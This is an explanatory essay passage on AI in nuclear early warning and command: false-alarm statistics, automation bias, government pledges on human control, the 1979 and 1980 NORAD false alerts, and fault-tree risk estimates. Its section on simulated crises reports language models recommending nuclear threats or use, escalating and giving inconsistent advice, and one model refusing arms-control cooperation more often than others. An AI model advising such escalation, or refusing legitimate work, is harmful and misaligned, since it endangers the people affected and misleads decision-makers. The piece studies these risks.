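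Software then has to combine the reports by working out whether a satellite's detection and a radar's track belong to the same object. AI could do this for many more sensors at once and might get better at telling warheads from decoys. Senior officers receive a summary with a map, the number of missiles, their likely targets and the time left, and a language model could write part of it. Finally, AI could propose responses. Planning staff currently prepare these long in advance, but Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate strike options continuously and re-rank them as new intelligence comes in.

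Mistakes at some of these points are easier to catch than at others. Another sensor can expose a false detection. An omission from a summary is much harder to notice, because readers do not know what the software left out. A list of options can mislead without containing an error, for instance if it includes several ways to strike but omits the option of waiting. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that such machine-made lists could leave out more creative solutions.

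Saltini and colleagues infer much of this from official speeches and plans. For example, they expect a new US Navy data link to include AI, although the manufacturer's description does not mention it. In the newest official statement, which goes further than earlier ones, Admiral Correll of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He did not say whether the data included live missile warnings.

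### Learning from attacks that have never happened

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key difficulty. Very little data exists from nuclear crises, and each crisis depended on the history and habits of the states involved. A model that learned from other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

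The shortage affects testing as well as training. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a detector misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, engineers would need to try it on about 3,000 real attacks without a miss. Simulations can supply that many trials, but they test the detector only against attacks that its developers have imagined.

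False alarms are easier to study because sensors constantly record space launches, forest fires and odd reflections. But most of these recordings come from ordinary days. The detector would matter most when an opponent was jamming radars and firing conventional missiles, and it might never have processed data from similar conditions.

The rarity of attacks also distorts a model's confidence estimates. If attacks made up one in 100,000 of its training examples, a model could be right 99.999 per cent of the time by never reporting an attack. Developers can avoid this by adding simulated attacks until attacks make up, say, half of the examples. But the model then learns that attacks are common and, unless developers correct for this, will be far too confident that any given alarm is real.

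### How much a single alarm means

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the events a detector examines is a real attack, and that the detector reports 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true frequency of attacks.

In 100 million such events there would be 1,000 attacks. The detector would report 999 of them, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would therefore be real, even though it classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, by which the odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false-alarm rate.

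(1 ÷ 99,999) × (0.999 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 0.01

If half of a model's training examples were attacks, it would report 99.9 per cent confidence that the same alarm was a real attack. An officer who saw that figure without knowing how the developers had trained the model could easily mistake a probable false alarm for a near-certain attack.

A second detector that was just as accurate and made its errors independently would confirm 998 of the 999 real alarms but repeat only about 100 of the 100,000 false ones. An alarm raised by both detectors would then be real about 91 per cent of the time. If the second detector made exactly the same errors as the first, it would repeat all 100,000 false alarms, and the figure would stay at 1 per cent. Most real pairs would fall between these extremes.

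| Share of one detector's false alarms whose cause also triggers the other | Chance that an alarm from both is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

If only one false alarm in a hundred is shared, the result falls from 91 per cent to about 50 per cent. Engineers would struggle to detect such a small overlap in testing, because they would have to collect thousands of false alarms and trace the cause of each.

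### Whether every subsystem could be wrong at once

Stefanovich objected to concerns of this kind in about 2019, responding to a Nuclear Threat Initiative scenario in which warning systems give a false report during a crisis. He wrote that a warning system has many parts and that a state would be very unlikely to order retaliation based on a report from only one. He also thought it very unlikely that all the parts would malfunction, or that hackers would make them all give the same false information.

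He is probably right that such a failure is very unlikely, but so is a real attack, and an officer facing an alarm has to compare the two probabilities. In the example with independent detectors, both raise a false alarm in only one in a million harmless events, yet about one in eleven of their joint alarms is false.

His objection also depends on the subsystems being independent. Infrared satellites and radars detect different things, so he has a good case for the older systems he probably had in mind. AI could weaken that case if one model merged the satellite and radar data, or if separate models shared training data or corrupted inputs. The subsystems also do not have to agree exactly, because a radar crew that already knows a satellite has reported a launch may interpret an unclear track as a missile.

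The closest historical case is the exercise data that reached NORAD's live displays in November 1979. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have taken that exercise for a real attack. A realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would report, so only someone who looked beyond the data could recognise it as false. This argument is convincing if the AI took its data from the computer running the exercise. If it took readings straight from the satellites and radars, it would have found no missiles, as the officers did when they checked. Designers can therefore preserve much of the protection Stefanovich relied on by letting officers see the original readings without going through the software that combines them.

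Stefanovich added that the risk of a hasty decision would be higher during a military crisis between nuclear powers. A government that expected an attack might not wait for every subsystem to confirm it.

### How AI could reduce false alarms

AI could also make false alarms rarer. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. Other software could look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest the sensor is faulty. This would be useful because faulty equipment has caused several of the known nuclear false alarms. Checking sensors this way is also among the safer uses of AI, because technicians can examine a suspect sensor when no missile is on the way. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* likewise describes the risks as lower where people have time to review the machine's work and a clear way to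 judge it.

The possible gains are large. If a filter removed nine-tenths of the false alarms in the example above and no real ones, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 1 to about 9 per cent. For an alarm confirmed by an independent detector without the filter, the chance would rise from 91 to 99 per cent.

A filter that removes false alarms may also remove some real warnings, so its owner has to choose how strict to make it. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate even if it misses the first warning, so it should accept a few more misses in return for fewer false alarms. A country that fears losing its whole force in the first strike may instead accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. The same software could therefore be much safer in one country than in another.

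Messmer also suggests that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. In an attack on American silos, officers might need about three minutes after detection to make a first assessment. If AI did the same work in one minute, the president would have two more minutes, which is valuable when the whole decision may take place in about twelve. But AI could not shorten the wait for radar confirmation, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon.

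Human judgment is fallible too, especially under stress. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous. For example, a program might remind officers that no radar had confirmed a satellite's report, or that five missiles would be an unlikely first strike. Stanislav Petrov thought of both points in 1983, but another officer might not have. Rautenbach also warns that the limitations of AI could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning" if developers do not address them.

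### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only their instruments. Students with the aid noticed roughly 60 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its mistaken advice when it contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be correct.

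*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants made an initial choice, some received advice that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' reliance on advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser seemed.

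A short introduction to AI could therefore make an officer more vulnerable to automation bias than no training at all. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. Warning officers train for years and know what a false alarm could lead to, which may make them less prone to this bias, but they also work under much greater time pressure, which may make them more prone to it. No public experiment of this kind has used serving nuclear warning crews.

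Conventional warfare provides some evidence from trained operators. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado whose two crew members died, even though, as Messmer notes, human operators were in the loop. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, and the Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a small rate of misidentification could make a "hostile" label more likely to be wrong than right. Messmer also cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, lacked the time to check its recommendations.

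Agahi gives a more recent example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in that war. The deaths alone do not show how much anyone relied on the software, and bad intelligence can also mislead planners who don't use AI.

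### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that drafts options for a commander would introduce its own tendencies. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, is the largest test of these tendencies. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the threat. They gave every prompt to each of eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the answer choices each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

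In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE recommended a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its responses, and GLM did so most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were to threaten nuclear use. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's responses, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

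The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of its prompts. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that another run might have given very different advice. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

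On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by four to eight percentage points. Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

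Jensen and colleagues also review earlier simulations, many of which let a crisis develop over several turns. In one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, often suddenly and in a few cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis. Threats were more likely to provoke the other side than to make it back down, and the models never made concessions. One or both sides used nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games.

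Payne's result looks very different from the benchmark's rate of under 2 per cent, but the tasks were different too. The benchmark asks for a single decision in a situation that the model did not create. In Payne's games, each side had to respond to its opponent's last move, so one threat could lead to another. A model that seems restrained when it answers one question could still give dangerous advice over a long crisis.

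None of these experiments can predict what a state would do. In a real crisis, a government can ask for more information, consult its allies or send a private message, but the benchmark offered none of these choices. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of responses, though most of the alternatives they gave resembled an existing option. The researchers did not give the same scenarios to human experts, so it is unclear whether an 8 or 22 per cent rate of nuclear threats is high. The differences between countries may reflect bias or the countries' real policies. In one sample, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

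The simulations are better evidence about the models as advisers. They show that the advice can change with the model, the wording or even just the run. They don't measure how often an officer would follow it, which would require an experiment comparing officers with and without a model's help. Developers will also replace the eight versions tested, and a military version with its own instructions and classified documents could behave differently.

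### What governments have promised

In August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some statement about human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these statements.

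| State | Recent public statement | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| France | Joint promise of 2022, which France cited again in 2026 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Joint promise of 2022, and "human political control" at all times | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the US, November 2024) | No |
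| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Unclear |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (February 2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Israel, North Korea | None | |

The American statement of May 2026 shows that the Trump administration has kept its predecessor's policy. Congress adopted narrower wording in its defence act for 2025, which requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions but does not mention the information on which they are based. Kimball points out that the promise about nuclear weapons was in the 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI, which other states could join, but is not in the published version.

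Most of these texts are statements of national policy, which a government can change on its own. They also leave their main terms undefined. In the Pentagon's usage, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person's authorisation to attack a target, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act by itself but a person can stop it. These definitions fit weapons such as missile batteries better than warning systems, which do not attack targets. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by such terms. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) recommends that talks move on to how much human control each use of AI requires and where the red lines should be. In December 2024, Russia objected to putting terms like "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

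The UN General Assembly has tried to set a common standard in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to tell other governments how they carry these policies out. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

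The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global governance of the AI-nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France and the United Kingdom thus opposed a text that cites their own promise with approval. They may have disliked its repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons, or its demand for human control over whole command systems as well as decisions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote to the Trump administration's wider resistance to international rules on AI. Explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI, the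 US delegation said it did not want to start moving towards centralised global control of the technology.

The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 has moral authority but binds no government. More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed it (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*). It came out of an assembly of over 200 prominent people and representatives of research institutions (ICN, *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*). The declaration calls for binding rules on AI and for humans alone to make decisions about war and nuclear weapons (Bartonitschek, *Rom*). The physicist David Gross, one of the speakers, admitted that its proposals were simple and familiar.

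A binding treaty would still be hard to enforce. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that limits on AI in nuclear command would be impossible to verify. Satellites can count silos but cannot show what a computer is doing. Inspectors on site would have to examine the code that was actually running, and a state could easily disguise that code's purpose. Promises to limit AI may still be useful at home, where a government can inspect its own code and refuse to buy systems that break its rules.

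### When the human is not an independent check

Having a human make the final decision helps only if that person can catch the machine's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, so a human is technically in the loop, but a leader with no other information has almost no basis for disagreeing.

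Suppose two officers with the same formal role in the loop review alarms from the detector in the earlier example, whose alarms are real 1 per cent of the time. Both officers accept 99 per cent of the real alarms. The first checks each alarm against separate evidence and rejects 99 per cent of the false ones, so about half of the alarms this officer passes on are real. The second has only the machine's summary and rejects 10 per cent of the false ones, so only about 1 per cent of the alarms this officer passes on are real.

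Governments could give officers a better chance of catching errors. A radar crew could record its own judgment before seeing the AI's conclusion from the satellite data. Officers could have direct access to the original readings and a telephone line to the people operating the sensors. The AI's summary could show which sensors had detected nothing and how often similar alarms had been false. These measures take time, which is an argument for using any minutes AI saves to check its conclusions.

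Kimball also proposes firmer limits, under which AI used for warning would have no physical connection to the systems that authorise a launch, and AI would not choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. These rules are more specific than a promise to keep a human in the loop, and a government could check its own compliance with them. But they would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning that a machine had produced and an officer had approved.

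The most direct way to test whether an officer judges an AI's output independently is to insert errors into that output during exercises and count how many the officer rejects. An officer who accepts nearly all of them is not an effective check on the AI. The people running the exercise would also have to keep its false data off the live warning displays, where exercise data appeared in 1979.

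## How the three conditions combine

The exercise data on NORAD's displays in 1979 became dangerous because NORAD's computers also sent it to other command posts, and some of the forces under those posts would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. A mistaken launch of this kind requires a flaw that causes an error, a connection that carries the error to people who can act on it, and forces kept so ready that those people have too little time to catch it. Because all three conditions are necessary, the risk behaves more like a product than a sum. If one condition becomes twice as bad, the risk doubles, but if all three do, the risk is eight times as high.

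### The simulated attack of November 1979

In the late 1970s, NORAD tested new software on the same system that processed its live warnings. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. It was years late, and NORAD had to build it from standard military computers that lacked the capacity for the job. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live system.

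NORAD was running attack-simulation software as a test, and the simulation somehow moved to the regular displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. The Archive has since reported that the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

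The same information appeared simultaneously at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. The alarm went no further because the satellites and radars themselves had detected no launches. NORAD then acquired a separate $16 million test facility so that software under test would no longer share a system with live warnings.

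### The failed chip of June 1980

The next serious alarm came when a chip failed in the device that assembled NORAD's test messages. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each had the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated the incident for the Senate Armed Services Committee and describe it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

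At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. When SAC telephoned NORAD, officers there had no sign of an attack, and they had no display showing what their own equipment was sending out. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Some time later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

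Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no sensible order, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC could check the sensors for itself because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD's computers.

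The effort to end the alarm also had side effects. American officers used three levels of conference call: a missile display conference to examine a detection, a threat assessment conference to bring in more senior people, and a missile attack conference to bring in the president. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, this call also prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off, and the plane took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed nothing was wrong. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false data returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

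Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been "close to unleashing nuclear war". GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions are fair. SAC could stand its bombers down, and by October 1980 nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. But one broken 46-cent chip had been enough to make crews start the engines of nuclear bombers. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert like this and respond with their own. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

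The senators' figures also suggest that a computer fault was far more likely to reach senior officers than a misleading sensor reading was. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Two of these detections, a falling rocket body and an unusual Soviet training launch, led to a threat assessment conference. The rocket body led the Pentagon to wake Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. He wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its computers and communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, so perhaps four times in the same period. At least two of those faults also led to a threat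 assessment conference. The numbers are small and NORAD had kept no proper records, but the difference makes sense because analysts checked odd sensor readings before passing them on, while the chip's output reached SAC looking like a finished warning.

An AI program that wrote summaries for commanders would sit in much the same place as that chip, between the analysis and the people who act on it. The chip's errors were easy to recognise because they were random, but a language model's error would probably read like a sensible report. Command posts that used the same model could also all receive the same wrong account. Of the three clues that exposed the 1980 alarm as false, only the direct sensor readings would then remain.

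### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents fits the 1980 alarm well. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving people little chance to pause or improvise. Perrow considered a university complex but loosely coupled, a dam tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear power station both complex and tightly coupled. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both, meaning that they may be rare but no amount of care will prevent them all. Even an extra safety device can cause one, because it is another part that may interact with the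 rest.

NORAD's line checks were a device of this kind. Digital components and connections make nuclear forces more complex, and readiness is a form of tight coupling. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, quotes 2019 testimony in which General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. Hyten added that he could not "effectively explain" why the system was so reliable, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier along many different paths.

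Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a real satellite came over the horizon. In another case, SAC kept a bomber in the air near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles away with four nuclear bombs aboard. If one had exploded, the sudden loss of contact with Thule would have looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm.

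Sagan also thought that organisations learn badly from such events, because an honest account might embarrass the people in charge. The National Security Archive notes that he criticised officials for blaming the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a wrong tape or a cheap chip instead of on the system's design. Test data caused trouble in 1962 and again in 1979, which supports his view.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, had reached more hopeful conclusions. They studied air traffic control, electricity supply and aircraft carriers, and found far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. These "high-reliability organisations" made safety a priority, trained constantly, kept backups, and let the person who knew most about a problem act on it, whatever their rank. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could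 stop a landing. La Porte answered Sagan's book in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He argued that the Berkeley group had tried to explain how some organisations did so well with dangerous technology, and had never promised that good organisation could prevent every accident.

The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the argument for either side, because Perrow expected the worst accidents to be rare. The amount of practice people get is a better guide to where each theory applies. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and soon learns from a mistake. Warning officers also get plenty of practice at dismissing harmless signals, with more than 3,700 routine missile display conferences in the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater examined. The Berkeley group's ideas fit that work well. But no crew has had practice with a real attack, or with a convincing false one during a war, and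 Perrow's pessimism is harder to dismiss in those cases. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether officers who were so good at recognising bad data could have coped with a real attack that began with bad data.

### A fault tree for nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The paper calls this inadvertent war, though many writers would class it as accidental. It uses a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back through the events that could lead to it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

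The model's main path has three steps: a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, escalation to a conference with the national leader, and a decision to launch. False alarms occur at random at a constant average rate of *x* per year, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). A second path covers a crisis, when even a single sensor's report might be treated as an attack if nobody resolved it in time. A third begins with a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for the other's first strike.

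Barrett and colleagues took their alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, the last years for which NORAD released them. Missile display conferences ranged from 43 to 255 a year. There were no threat assessment conferences in four of the seven years and two in each of the other three. The researchers set the yearly chance of a crisis between zero and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent as the most likely value because the Cuban missile crisis was the one clear case in 50 years. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They then drew 10,000 sets of inputs from ranges like these and calculated a result for each.

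The table gives the median results, and the effects of two measures that would give leaders more time or make a quick launch impossible.

| Assumption about leaders | Chance of a mistaken launch per year | If both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | If both lower their alert level half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might launch in calm periods or a crisis | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
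| Would launch only in a crisis | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

A yearly chance of 0.9 per cent means about one mistaken launch in 110 years. But the middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent, so the top of that range was 350 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues therefore gave more weight to ranges and trends than to any single figure.

The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For events that had never happened, they used a formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjusts for the cases in which the event did not occur. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). With one case, the estimate is one in three, which mainly reflects the shortage of evidence rather than how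 leaders behave. Oddly, the formula also raises the model's probability that each false alarm will reach the leader when such alarms are rarer, because there are fewer cases of officers dismissing them.

The historical record does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch, from 1975 to 2012, would be grounds for rejecting a yearly risk above 8 per cent. But the chance of 37 such years would still be 47 per cent if the yearly risk were 2 per cent, their average estimate, and 99 per cent if it were 0.02 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely if the lower figure is right.

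Barrett and colleagues also treated the Russian warning system as equivalent to the American one and assumed that most of their inputs varied independently. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, had used a different method and reached a similar figure of about 1 per cent a year, but his figure covered every cause of nuclear war, so it is weak support for their estimate. Hellman gives a better reason for using the method in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which is that it can reveal paths to disaster that people would otherwise overlook. RAND, which also drew simple fault trees, found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing this risk.

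The model's treatment of time is useful even if its totals are not. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls steadily the longer officers work on it. If the average alarm takes *y* minutes to resolve and the decision has to come within *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). In an invented example where the average is two minutes, about one alarm in 150 would be unresolved after ten minutes, and about one in 12 after five. Halving the time available would therefore make an unresolved alarm about twelve times as likely. AI that also halved the average checking time would exactly cancel this increase, if its checks were as reliable as the slower ones.

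### Multiplying the three conditions

A simpler calculation with invented figures shows what happens when all three conditions change together. Suppose a country's warning and command systems produce 20 significant faults a year. Each fault has a 1 per cent chance of reaching decision-makers as an apparent attack, and if it does, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they launch before catching the error.

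20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002 mistaken launches a year

This is once in 5,000 years. If all three figures double, the result is 40 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.0016, or once in 625 years, which is eight times as often. Halving all three would give once in 40,000 years, so AI that found flaws, filtered out faults and gave officers more time could reduce the risk by the same factor of eight.

The calculation is valid only if the three terms are independent, and a common cause can easily make them dependent. In the first example, one fault in 100,000 both reaches decision-makers and escapes their checks. The risk doubles if another one in 100,000 does so because a single program creates the alarm and also hides the sensor readings that would show the alarm to be false. If one fault in 1,000 is of this kind, the country can expect a mistaken launch about every 50 years.

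A crisis raises all three terms at once. Faults become more common as forces move and opponents probe each other's networks. Officers pass more alarms upward and have less time and inclination to doubt them. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD officers in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so one false sensor report could supply the second. NORAD also worried that sabotage might cause a sensor to fail, so in a crisis even a broken sensor could count as a sign of attack.

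Suppose that for one month faults are five times as common, ten times as likely to reach decision-makers and fifty times as likely to escape their checks. The danger is then 2,500 times the normal level, and the chance of a mistaken launch in that month is about 4 per cent, as much as in 200 calm years. With one such crisis every 50 years, the long-run rate is about one launch in 970 years. Multiplying the correct long-run averages of the three terms gives about one launch in 4,500 years, which understates the risk by a factor of nearly five because it ignores that the high values occur together.

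Professional planners face the same difficulty. Hayes analysed a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that multiplies the chances that a weapon will survive until launch, work properly and get through the enemy's defences. The calculation leaves out the chance that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, though the armed services have to measure it. A radio link between the airborne command posts and the missile silos gets the top grade if it works 99 per cent of the time over a year, but that year would normally be peaceful, and the link could be far less reliable under attack. Hayes concludes that such methods may give commanders false confidence in their control of a nuclear war. He also found no public standard for how reliable AI in the system would have to be.

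Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply terms in a similar way to study how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. They acknowledge that treating each path separately understates the danger where paths reinforce one another, and can count a shared cause, such as the spread of AI, more than once. This method is useful for finding which term matters most, but not for predicting when a war will happen.

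### The four cyber scenarios

Some attacks on nuclear systems do not depend on all three conditions. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (2018) presents four scenarios that a group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts analysed for NTI in 2017. The table shows which conditions each scenario needs.

| Scenario | Flaw in components or software | Connection | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
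| Warning systems falsely report an attack during a crisis | Needed | Needed | Needed for a mistaken launch |
| A cyberattack cuts communications between officials, operators and weapons, or with other governments | Needed | Needed | Not needed, but adds pressure to act |
| An adversary puts a flaw or malicious code into a weapon, for instance through a supplier | The attack itself | Delivery of the part is enough | Not needed |
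| An adversary gains control of a weapon by theft or by defeating its security devices | Needed | Helpful, though an insider may manage without | Needed for a launch, not for a theft |

Only the false warning needs all three conditions. Removing any one of them would also do the most good in that case. Taking weapons off alert would not help against a supplier's flaw, which could disable a warhead in a depot as easily as one on a missile. Taking them off alert could even make theft easier if the warheads spent more time in storage or on the road.

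The loss of communications is harder to classify. It does not launch anything by itself, and a country with its warheads in storage could wait for repairs, but a country with missiles on high alert might not. Stefanovich, citing Chatham House, describes a related danger. If one side hints that it can disable missiles by cyberattack before they launch, the other may decide to use its weapons early in a conflict, while they still work. If the hint was a bluff, it has then failed as a deterrent, but if the first side really believes in its cyberweapons, it may take risks that start the war.

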